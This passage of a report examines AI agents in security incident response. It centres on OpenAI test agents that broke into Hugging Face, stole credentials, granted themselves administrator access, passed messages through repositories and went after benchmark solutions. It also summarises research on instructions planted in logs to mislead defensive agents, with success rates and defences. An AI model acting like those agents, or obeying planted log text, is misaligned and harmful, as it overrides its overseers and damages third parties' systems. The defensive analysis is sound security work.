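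An investigator can just as easily overlook one successful read of a stored record among thousands of noisy failures. Hatagale reports that one such record contained 136 keys. The investigator has to find the few actions that changed what the intruder could do next, and the number of log entries is a poor guide to which actions those were.

Some outside evidence supports the reconstruction. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, describes two public repositories in which the agents stored material during the attack. A threat-monitoring system had catalogued 544 objects in them, and its operators retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files. The uploads ran from 17:01 UTC on Saturday to 01:38 on Sunday, a period that includes both Saturday evening events in Hugging Face's timeline. But this evidence covers less than nine of the campaign's roughly 108 hours,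 and only the activity that passed through those two repositories.

Hugging Face's total also includes only the actions it could recover. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face reported tens of thousands of automated actions, but the later reconstruction contains 17,613. The earlier description may have been imprecise, or some actions may have left no usable record.

### What the intruders reached

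The intruders probably got the data they were looking for. Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was in five datasets. In the version of the reconstruction that skybrian quotes, these held solutions to two cybersecurity benchmarks, ExploitGym and CyberGym. The version that Schneier quoted on 3 August says only that the names and files suggest a connection with those benchmarks. The intruders also read some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face therefore probably stopped the intrusion only after it had succeeded, so the case is weak evidence that AI-assisted detection can prevent a theft.

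The damage to Hugging Face's own systems was wider. OpenAI's report says the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in production, gained full control of at least one production server, and obtained production credentials and limited internal data. They also downloaded four private Hugging Face code repositories. noze says the intruders established themselves on eleven servers, which is compatible with OpenAI's "at least one".

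The accounts are harder to reconcile on administrator rights. OpenAI reports that the agents had the equivalent of administrator access to one group of servers and a privileged program running in another. Hatagale, summarising Hugging Face's reconstruction, says they were administrators of both groups. The two accounts could be defining administrator access differently, or either company's logs could have gaps. The difference hardly matters for recovery, because Hugging Face would have to treat both groups as compromised.

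For a platform operator, the worst outcome would be a change to something that customers download, because a poisoned software package could carry the attack into thousands of other companies. This was a real possibility, since the intruders had permission to write to Hugging Face's source code and tried to use it. Hugging Face looked for unauthorised changes to the code and to the automated steps that build its software, and found none. It also compared the digests of its published packages and container images with the expected values, and they all matched. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so a changed file would almost certainly have a different one.

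This check is stronger evidence than a search of the logs, because an intruder may delete a log entry but can't easily alter a package without changing its digest. The evidence that little data left the company is less direct. noze reports that the intruders read an internal database but didn't write to it, and that network traffic records rule out bulk copying.

Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of bulk copying in the logs investigators reviewed doesn't mean nothing was taken. The four downloaded repositories and the stolen files in the public ones show that some data was taken. An outside company retrieved those files, so others may have too.

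The damage was also limited because the agents were looking for test answers and apparently weren't trying to destroy data or demand a ransom. A malicious intruder with the same administrator rights could have done much more harm in those 39 and a half hours. According to Hatagale, Hugging Face's permission system also refused every real attempt to change its cloud infrastructure. The modest customer impact is therefore not a good measure of how well the detection worked.

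### Recovery

Removing the intruders took more than closing the flaws they had used. They had set up programs on several servers that restarted one another, so deleting a single program would not have removed them. The stolen credentials would also have let them return through an ordinary login. Hugging Face lists these steps:

- It closed the flaws in its dataset processing that had let the intruders in.
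- It removed their access across the affected groups of servers and rebuilt the compromised machines.
- It revoked and replaced the credentials known to be affected, then began replacing others as a precaution.
- It tightened the rules on which programs its servers will accept.
- It brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

Hugging Face also advised all its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, because on 16 July it was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data.

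Replacing a wider set of credentials as a precaution may disable a stolen key that the analysis agents overlooked in the reconstruction. But each replacement can break a service that depends on the old key, so it helps to have an accurate list of affected credentials and start with those.

OpenAI's own investigation provides a small independent check on that list. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so because the intruders had used them in the attack, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. This shows that Hugging Face had caught those credentials within a week, but not how many others it missed.

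Several of the weaknesses had little to do with AI. According to the reconstruction, they included unsafe dataset processing, overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid for too long, and a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same flaws. Similarly, noze attributes the seriousness of the incident to a few ordinary configuration mistakes. The agents did, however, try many more routes than a person would have had the patience for. Fixing a shared administrator account would have limited the attack, however quickly anyone detected it.

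### Hours instead of days

Hugging Face says its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days. The training organisation SANS says the team rebuilt its timelines across several systems in about a day, a job that once took three or four.

The claim is plausible. At one minute per action, four analysts working ten-hour days would need just over a week to read the log once. If someone had already grouped the actions, they would need two to three days. Neither figure includes time for decoding the hidden data, which would have been slow by hand.

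However, nobody gave the same logs to a second group of analysts without a language model and measured how long they took or how many mistakes they made. The usual time is an estimate that depends on the size of the team, its other software and how complete an account it wants. An experienced analyst might have skipped most of the failed attempts and gone straight to the stolen credentials. Hugging Face also has some interest in the result, since its business is hosting open-weight models such as the one it used.

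The answer also depends on when the investigation counts as finished. By 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and had extracted indicators of compromise, but it didn't yet know which model had attacked it or whether customers' data was affected. The detailed reconstruction came out on 27 July, two weeks after the attack. Some of that time no doubt went on checking and writing, but the hours Hugging Face claimed cover only part of the investigation.

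Faster analysis helped most with recovery, because the team needed the list of stolen credentials before it could revoke them. But even if the agents had rebuilt the timeline instantly on Monday, the intruders would already have had administrator rights since Saturday night.

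## Letting AI agents contain an attack

At Hugging Face, AI agents reconstructed the intrusion, but the security team cut off the intruders' network access. An agent with the right tools might have done that on Saturday evening, while the warning sat unread. The same tools would let an agent shut down a healthy server over a false alarm, and an attacker could try to trick it into doing so.

### Containment actions, from easiest to hardest to undo

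| Action | Effect on an intruder | Harm if the alarm is false | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add logging | None, but later moves leave more evidence | Storage costs, more private data in logs | Switch it off |
| Block an address | Closes one route, which the intruder can often replace | Cuts off everyone else who uses that address | Delete the rule |
| Suspend an account | Stops further logins with it | One person or program stops working | Reactivate the account |
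| Revoke credentials | Makes stolen passwords, keys and tokens useless | Every program that relies on them fails | Issue new ones and install them everywhere |
| Isolate a machine | Stops it from reaching other machines | Its services go offline | Reconnect it and repair interrupted work |
| Rebuild a cluster (a group of servers run as one) | Removes hidden programs along with the old machines | A long outage and possible loss of data | Only possible from backups |

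The order is approximate. Blocking an address that belongs to a payment company could easily cost more than isolating one laptop, because deleting the block takes seconds but doesn't recover the sales lost in the meantime.

OpenAI took most of these actions in response to its agents' behaviour last summer. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network scanning in its research environment. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. But agents in a test had already taken administrator control of an internal software service the day before. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that it had been compromised and took it offline. They preserved its storage, which mattered because a rebuild can destroy evidence, and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running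 about five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

The response on 20 July was much larger. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled 311 file repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages, and began rebuilding a whole cluster. The day before, agents had used a stolen signing key to issue themselves a new administrator credential, so revoking credentials would achieve little while they could still issue new ones.

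### Who makes the decision

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only recommends actions. It might advise isolating a server and list its evidence, and an engineer would then isolate the server using separate tools. Alternatively, the agent can prepare the exact action and carry it out once a person approves. This saves the engineer some work, but the intruder can continue the attack until someone responds.

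An agent can also act alone within limits. A company might let it suspend up to five ordinary employees' accounts a day, for an hour each, but never an administrator's account. The daily cap matters because an agent that makes one mistake may repeat it on every machine that shows the same symptom. A company can also combine the arrangements, so that the agent blocks addresses by itself but asks before it isolates a server.

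Requiring approval doesn't guarantee a good decision. At Hugging Face the warning didn't reach the right people in time, and at OpenAI on 27 June people reviewed the alert and made the wrong choice. OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for its most severe alerts and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building software to stop a test if nobody responds. This policy is easier to apply to research than to a platform, where customers would notice a pause immediately.

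### When an agent should act without waiting

A simple rule compares the damage an intruder would do during the delay with the cost of acting on a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *D* the damage that acting now would prevent, and *C* the cost of the action if there is no attack. The agent should act immediately if:

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The formula leaves out the disruption from containing a real attack, because the team would accept that disruption anyway once somebody approved the action. The rule assumes that whoever reviews the alert would decide correctly.

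Suppose 76% of flagged machines are compromised, as in the earlier example of grouping alerts by machine. An intruder on a server does $30,000 of damage an hour, and isolating a healthy server costs $60,000. If a responder can answer in ten minutes, *D* is $5,000. Acting immediately would prevent an average of 0.76 × $5,000 = $3,800 of damage, but false alarms would cost an average of 0.24 × $60,000 = $14,400, so the agent should wait for the responder.

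At three in the morning, a responder might need two hours. *D* is then $60,000, and acting immediately prevents an average loss of $45,600, so the agent should isolate the server. The break-even delay is about 38 minutes.

The result depends heavily on the quality of triage. If only 31% of flagged machines are compromised, as in the earlier example where some false alarms came in bursts, the expected cost of a wrong isolation rises to $41,400, while acting immediately prevents only $18,600 of damage. The agent should then wait, even at night.

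A milder action can be worth taking when isolating the server isn't. Suppose suspending the account that the suspected intruder is using would prevent half the damage, but would cost $2,000 if the alarm were false. If there is a 76% chance that the intrusion is real, suspending the account is worthwhile even when the wait for approval is only ten minutes, because it prevents $1,900 of damage on average and has an expected cost of $480. The agent could suspend the account immediately and ask before isolating the server.

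Real damage doesn't accumulate at a steady hourly rate, though. At Hugging Face, minutes of delay before the intruders obtained the administrator credential mattered far more than hours of delay afterwards. *p* is also hard to know, and if the agent estimates it from the logs, an attacker may be able to change the estimate.

### Instructions planted in logs

Logs record text that outsiders send, such as the username typed in a failed login or the web address requested. An attacker can write an instruction in either field. A model receives the logs and its owner's instructions together as text, and it may follow the attacker's instruction as if it came from the owner. This is called prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need a password, since even a blocked request usually leaves a log entry.

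In the simplest case, the attacker wants the agent to overlook an intrusion. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini and synthetic attack logs. Text that ordered the model to ignore its instructions never made it classify an attack as harmless, but text that falsely claimed a security administrator's authority did so 68% of the time when the model had no protection. Summaries were even easier to corrupt, with text that imitated the system's own formatting making the model omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases. When asked to recommend a response, the model advised doing nothing 39% of the time after reading the same kind of text.

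Pandey and Bhujang's average success rate across all jobs and kinds of text was 26.6%. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 83.4% for three production models. The lower average includes kinds of text that almost never worked, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the three production models were weaker.

The danger is greater when an agent can change the systems it reads about. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models cloud logs with planted commands and tools for running commands. The test software intercepted any commands the models issued. In 160 trials per model, Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command 86.2% of the time, GPT-4o 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never.

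In 19.4% of trials, even Sonnet ran another command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. Opus recognised the attack in 80% of trials but still ran a dangerous command in 15.6%. On harmless logs, with no attacker involved, Llama ran dangerous commands 44% of the time and Opus 18%. A company that gave either model these tools would need to worry about ordinary mistakes as well as planted instructions.

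Attackers can do better by offering an agent a plausible solution to its problem than by telling it to abandon its task. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in software services. They planted text that blamed a fault on a false cause and proposed a repair that would weaken security. The agents adopted the harmful repair in about 90% of 180 trials. Ordinary prompt injections, which told the agent to abandon its task, all failed when the researchers tried them on one of the services.

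The agents in that experiment ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 was somewhat more resistant. Shah's results also suggest that better models help a great deal. But an attacker can make many attempts, so even a low success rate matters if one success gives access to production systems.

The problem also affects commercial products. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that researchers from Tenet, which sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated an attack at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. The attack targeted agents connected to the monitoring and security services Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that the agent finds the attacker's instruction in the log entry or alert that records a blocked request. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking'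 Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown warns that when one agent can both read security logs and change production, "every field an outsider can write to becomes a command line".

Companies disagree about how urgent this is. The security firm LevelBlue built a proof of concept against a Microsoft service that summarises event logs, and Microsoft decided the issue didn't need immediate attention. That decision is easier to defend for a tool that only writes summaries than for one that can act, although a misleading summary can still delay containment.

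### Protections against planted instructions

The easiest protection is to tell the model what to do with the logs. When Shah added an instruction to report findings without making repairs, Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of trials, but no other model did so in more than 1.9%. The models no longer ran any dangerous commands when given harmless logs. This protection only works for an agent that isn't supposed to contain attacks.

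Pandey and Bhujang tried marking log fields as untrusted, removing suspicious phrases, and restricting the model to a few fixed answers. The best combination reduced the average success rate of attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%. Marking the fields cut the success rate of false authority claims from 68% to 15%, but adding fixed answers raised it to 33%. Karanjai and colleagues combined filters, stronger instructions and checks on the model's output, and found a residual vulnerability of 8.4%.

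Tests of filters that look for hostile text have produced conflicting results. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that raised detection of 200 hostile log entries from 25% to 94.5% and blocked one of 1,000 harmless entries. In Shah's test, Microsoft's commercial filter detected one of 32 texts planted in logs and Google's detected none, though both detected the same texts outside a log.

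The difference probably comes from the test material. Koutidis and colleagues took their hostile text from general collections of harmful chatbot requests, which look out of place in a log, while Shah's texts imitated routine repair instructions. Even if a filter did catch 94.5% of attempts, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would get at least one past it about 68% of the time.

Pasquini and colleagues had more success by removing the attacker's words. Their software finds the parts of each log entry that an outsider can write and replaces them with neutral labels, so a username becomes something like "User 12". When they repeated their attacks with this protection, none succeeded, and the agents still did their ordinary work.

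This is the most effective protection in these experiments, but it suits repair work better than intrusion detection. An engineer fixing a crashed service rarely needs to know what a visitor typed, but an investigator often does, because the text of a malicious request may be the best evidence of what the attacker tried. A company could let an agent with no power to act read the original text, and give only a short structured report to the agent that contains attacks. The first agent could still reach a false conclusion, but the attacker's words would never reach the second agent directly.

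Separate permissions limit the harm when other safeguards fail. A planted instruction can still mislead an agent with read-only access, but the agent can't carry it out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a cloud-engineering system that gives agents narrowly defined permissions and isolates their work. The paper reports that every test run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure. This suggests such limits are practical, but it doesn't show how well they withstand an attacker.

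Shah recommends read-only tools and human approval for any change, but didn't test either. Approval is likely to stop crude attacks and some of the model's own mistakes, but it is less reliable against a harmful repair that looks sensible. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, the agents often added accurate details about the company's software to the attacker's false explanation. Those details would make the explanation more convincing to a tired engineer.

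### Tests of autonomous defence

Simulated networks let researchers see what happens when an agent acts without approval. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) ran 18 trials of one staged attack on a small company network. After an alarm, a model could search a limited set of telemetry and submit a report in a fixed format. If the report confirmed an attack and contained a request for a network block, the only permitted action, the software applied the block.

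The agents contained 13 of the 18 attacks, and in those trials the intruder infected one machine and stole nothing. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files. In one of those five, the model wrongly concluded that there was no malicious program. In the other four, it didn't submit a valid report, so the software took no action. Requiring a strict report format protects against careless actions, but in those four trials it also let the attack continue.

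GPT-5.2 contained all six of its attacks, while GPT-4o-mini contained two of six, so newer models may solve much of the formatting problem. Every trial contained an attack, so the experiment didn't measure how often the models would block something harmless, which is the harder question. A response in under 76 seconds is valuable only if false alarms are rare enough to let the agent act alone. Barbieri and colleagues also didn't test planted instructions.

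Koutidis and colleagues tested more closely how well a model chooses actions. Their model picks from a short list, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and ordinary software checks the target and writes the command. Given 54 alerts about three staged attacks, the model proposed 41 actions, and the system held them all for human approval. Thirty-six were correct proposals to block an attacker's address. One named the wrong target, but the software's checks would have rejected it.

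The remaining four proposals were to block an address when the attacker was using a valid account. The permitted list included all four actions, but the attacker could have logged in again from another address. The list limits the harm a wrong choice can do but does not ensure that the choice is right. Three of the four researchers work for the security company Clone Systems, so these are a vendor's figures for its own design.

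Another line of research trains AI defenders by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. Much of it uses the CAGE challenges, a series of simulated networks. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes the second challenge, which has 13 machines and lets the defender monitor, analyse, clean or restore them, or set up decoys. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) notes that the defender can take only one action at a time across the whole network. The fourth challenge is more realistic because it adds traffic blocking and penalises a defender that stops ordinary users from working.

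According to *COHORT* (2026), defenders trained this way are hard to interpret and hard to adapt to a different network. Researchers have therefore started to combine them with language models. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), a language model advises the trained defender on which machines to analyse, clean or restore. A good score in such a simulation is weak evidence that the defender would work well at a company with thousands of machines, where restoring the wrong one may interrupt customers' work.

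None of these experiments let an agent act alone on a working company's network. Evidence from working companies tends to come from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for instance, estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. That monitoring reads the reasoning of OpenAI's own models, and a victim usually can't read the reasoning of an attacker's agent.

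## Detecting attacks on other organisations' systems

When an attack crosses several companies, each holds only part of the evidence. The victim can see what the intruder did on its machines, but often can't tell where the intruder came from. The developer of the attacker's model may have the attacker's instructions, but doesn't have the victim's logs. In the attack on Hugging Face, a week passed between the agents' last recorded action and the discovery that they were OpenAI's.

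### What each company can see

| Company | What it can see | What it usually can't see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Logins, commands and transfers on its own systems | Who is behind the address that contacted it | Contain the intruder and revoke credentials |
| Host of a machine used in passing | Which customer rents the machine, and its network traffic | Whether that traffic is an attack or the customer's normal work | Suspend the machine, preserve its data and tell the customer |
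| Software supplier | The faulty code, and logs from copies it runs itself | Attacks on copies that customers run | Fix the flaw and warn customers |
| Model developer | Requests, answers and tool commands that pass through its service | Work done with other models, and whether a command really succeeded | Ban accounts and warn the targets |

Suppose an attacker rents a server and uses a hosted model to steal a retailer's customer database. The model's developer has a record of the model trying to log in to the database at 14:03:12. The retailer's log shows a successful login in the same second from an unfamiliar address, and the company that rents out the server knows who was renting that address. To connect these records, somebody has to find a detail that appears in more than one of them.

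An unusual server name or a stolen password is good evidence that two investigations are linked, because it is unlikely to turn up in both by chance. Login times are much weaker evidence. If the retailer's database receives 1,000 logins an hour at random moments, the chance that at least one falls in any given second is about 24%, so a single match is very weak evidence. If the developer lists five logins and all five match to the second, the chance of coincidence falls to about 1 in 1,200. But this requires accurate clocks. If the investigators have to accept any login within a ten-second window, all five would match by chance about 73% of the time.

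If the attacker runs an open-weight model, no developer has a record of the attack, and the other companies have to manage without one.

### How OpenAI traced its own agents

OpenAI was in a better position than most model developers because it was running the agents itself. It still needed several alerts and a conversation with Hugging Face to work out what the agents had done.

When OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, responders had already linked the suspicious scanning to agents that were exchanging messages through an internal software service. Another alert led to a full incident on 5 July, but according to OpenAI, the response team didn't know about the message exchange or its significance. The June finding apparently hadn't reached that team eight days later, even within the same company.

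OpenAI tightened access to the service, reported the flaw to its supplier and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day by exploiting another flaw. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face, because agents in later runs carried it out. Knowing that agents in separate runs could share what they learned would have given OpenAI a better reason to delay restarting the tests.

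OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the internal service's accounts. Agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, six days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face. Nothing in the alert pointed to the earlier intrusion. If those agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, linking them to the Hugging Face intrusion might have taken much longer.

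The investigation led to a storage account at a company that OpenAI calls only Organization 1. The account belonged to one of the company's users, whose credential was already exposed on the internet. The agents used the account from 9 to 13 July to store files, including more credentials. Responders preserved files from the account and found among them the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke on 20 July.

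Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. This suggested a common source but didn't prove one, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. Hugging Face then reported that its investigators had also found the hostname of OpenAI's internal service and the same Organization 1 account. All three matches are hard to explain without a common source.

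The hostname alone might have identified the attacker earlier. OpenAI's staff could have recognised it immediately if they had received it on 17 July, but it isn't clear from the public accounts when Hugging Face found it. Hugging Face also had no reason to suspect that a worried customer was the source of the attack. Willison notes that OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same only when it asked for help revoking the credentials, a routine step to limit the damage.

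### Warning the other companies

The internal service was JFrog's Artifactory, which stores and distributes software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy, so JFrog could not see the attack and depended on OpenAI's report of 6 July and later reports. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes a fix for all customers. JFrog could protect the copies it runs in the cloud, but it had to ask customers who run their own copies to upgrade.

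JFrog says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Other customers probably had less help. JFrog's post is dated 27 July, and an advisory from the Dutch national cyber centre (NCSC), *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), is dated 31 July. Such notices reach companies that neither OpenAI nor JFrog could contact individually. Attackers can also use them to learn which software to examine, so publication increases the risk to the companies that upgrade last.

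The outside server that the agents used as a base ran on Modal, a cloud platform. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code, according to Willison (2026). Bubna said the agents had not compromised Modal's platform itself. Hugging Face amended its account to make the same distinction, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

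Modal had no flaw in its platform to fix, and only the customer could decide whether the application should be public. But an outsider who has only an address may be unable to contact the customer, whereas Modal knows who the customer is. OpenAI said on 28 July that its agents had entered four accounts on four services, and promised to notify the services' owners directly. Public reports don't show when the four account holders learned of the intrusions, or from whom.

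Organization 1 had a similar role. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1's systems beyond the use of one account, so the organisation's security team may have had nothing unusual to notice. A valid user was uploading files to a storage service, which is normal use.

Outside researchers also found evidence in the agents' files, which they retrieved from public Hugging Face repositories. According to their article on SC World, SC Media's website, the files contained working credentials, including a database credential with no expiry date. The researchers reported the credentials to the affected party and didn't publish them.

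The researchers distinguish between material that was deliberately published and material that is only publicly accessible. Anyone could download Hugging Face's internal configuration from those repositories, but nobody at Hugging Face had chosen to publish it. The researchers say they only read the files and did not run anything or log in to anyone's systems. This limit is sensible because testing whether a stolen password still works means entering the system it protects, which the owner can do without intruding.

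### Detection by model developers

When an outside customer uses a model to carry out an attack, the developer can see only the requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a developer detecting an attack from this evidence. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into other organisations, and it attributed the campaign to the Chinese state.

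The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Detecting such an attack poses the same correlation problem as the triage pipeline, except that the weak signals are spread across conversations instead of machines. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but it doesn't specify which signal triggered it or how long the group had been active.

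The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It also used Claude to analyse the investigation data.

Like isolating a machine, banning an account alerts the attacker, who can then open a new account or switch to another company's model, where Anthropic can't see what they do. Waiting would have let Anthropic learn more about the attacks, but its model would have kept helping with them.

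A developer can also misjudge what an attacker achieved. Claude sometimes told the operators it had obtained credentials that turned out not to work, or presented public information as a discovery. An investigator who believed those claims would count break-ins that never happened. Only the target's own telemetry can confirm what the attacker achieved, which is another reason to contact the target early.

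The report drew considerable criticism. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were standard ones defenders could already detect. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that without indicators, other organisations couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency, welcomed the disclosure but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to intervene.

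Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This is a partial answer, because Anthropic could warn the targets it saw in Claude's records, and its partners could search their own systems. But the group may also have attacked organisations without using Claude, and any of those without an agreement received no indicators to search for. One of Beaumont's objections also somewhat weakens the other, since missing indicators matter less if existing detection rules already catch the techniques.

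Outsiders couldn't check the attribution either. Klein cited the choice of targets, the operators' office hours and overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, but said he couldn't disclose all the evidence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun accusing Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. The accusation doesn't refute the findings, but it shows why it is valuable for a firm with a commercial interest in the subject to provide evidence that other companies can check.

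### Provider reports in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes indicators of compromise for several of them, including a Russian-speaking espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft had described part of the operation's method in July.

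Evidence from two companies with different telemetry is stronger than evidence from one. But the two companies' findings may not be fully independent, because Anthropic published two months after Microsoft and could have drawn on its work. The indicators may also have been useful only briefly, because the operators' agents automatically rebuilt any malicious program that a security product recognised.

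The 2026 cases also show a serious weakness in how developers detect attacks. Several groups stole API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use a hosted model, and used them to run their attacks. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing their own requests with those of the legitimate owners.

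When an attacker uses a stolen key, the developer sees a known customer's valid key, much as a company sees a valid login when an intruder has an employee's password. Checking a customer's identity when it opens an account doesn't help. The developer has to notice that the key's use has changed, then warn the owner, who is also a victim. Banning the account without a warning could stop the owner's products from working and leave the theft undiscovered.

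Warning victims in time is also difficult. In one ShinyHunters case, the intruders went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ten-day investigation is fine for a public report, but the target needs a warning on the first day, even if the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic says it contacted victims, authorities and industry partners in the ShinyHunters cases but doesn't say when, so readers can't judge whether the warnings came early enough to limit the damage.

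The number of cases makes it harder to give individual warnings. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, an average of 16 a week. Automated safeguards and human investigators together found these accounts, so the figure excludes any that both missed, as well as other developers' customers.

### Permission to enter and permission to share

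A company that has traced an attack to someone else's server may want to look inside it or shut it down. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits access that a person knows to be unauthorised. Both laws make allowances for law enforcement, but neither exempts a victim pursuing an intruder.

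A defender's options therefore depend on the owner's permission. Hugging Face was free to tell Modal that a Modal customer's machine was attacking Hugging Face, and Modal could act on its own platform under its contract with that customer. The agents' earlier break-in did not give Hugging Face the right to enter the machine. The rule also has practical reasons behind it, because the machine's owner is often another victim and a hurried outsider could destroy evidence or interrupt somebody's business.

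Hugging Face's own response shows how unclear the boundary can be. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it retrieved the agents' logs from the outside server during a "counter-intervention" to stop the intrusion, but doesn't say whether Modal or its customer agreed. With permission, this would be ordinary cooperation, but without it much would depend on how Hugging Face got the logs, since reading a file that is open to everyone is very different from running commands on someone else's machine. OpenAI likewise reports a "controlled process" to preserve and remove files at Organization 1 but doesn't say who authorised it.

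Hacking laws are also hard to apply when nobody told an agent to enter a system. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya considers that the agents' actions would probably fall under the US Act if a person had performed them, but that the lack of a human operator complicates the case. It also sees a possible gap in UK law over the reckless or negligent release of a system that can cause such harm. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) raise the same question of US liability about Anthropic, whose models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. A defender would face similar uncertainty if its containment agent followed an intruder into another company's server, though there would be less doubt about intent if its staff had ordered the pursuit.

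Sharing evidence is legally safer than entering another organisation's system. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* describes the US law that authorises companies to share threat information with the government and one another. *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, by the law firm Hunton, explains that the law also covers monitoring and defensive measures. But the law's definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that gives unauthorised access to another party's system, or substantially harms it, without that party's consent. A company can therefore share an attacker's address under this law, but can't rely on the law to justify breaking into the system at that address.

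The law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the protections for companies that share threat information, including immunity from antitrust claims and from liability for disclosing personal information related to a threat. Companies must first remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat. This requirement matters for model developers because their records of an attack may contain customer data stolen from the victim. If the attacker used a stolen API key, the records also mix the attacker's requests with those of an innocent customer. A developer can usually warn a target by sending the relevant addresses, account names and times, without handing over whole conversations.

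The law behind these protections expired on 30 September 2025, soon after Anthropic's ten-day investigation of the espionage campaign, and Congress didn't restore it until November. It lapsed again briefly in early 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups consider the law essential to Gold Eagle, a US Treasury clearinghouse meant to help companies and agencies find and fix vulnerabilities quickly. Senator Rand Paul has held up a long-term renewal over free-speech concerns.

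According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the cyber sharing law's current extension ends on 11 December 2026, and the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law to 2035. If the law lapsed, companies could still warn one another, but they would be less certain of their legal protection. Consulting lawyers before sending an address could easily use up the three hours in which the warning would have helped.

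## Why model safeguards block defenders and how verification helps

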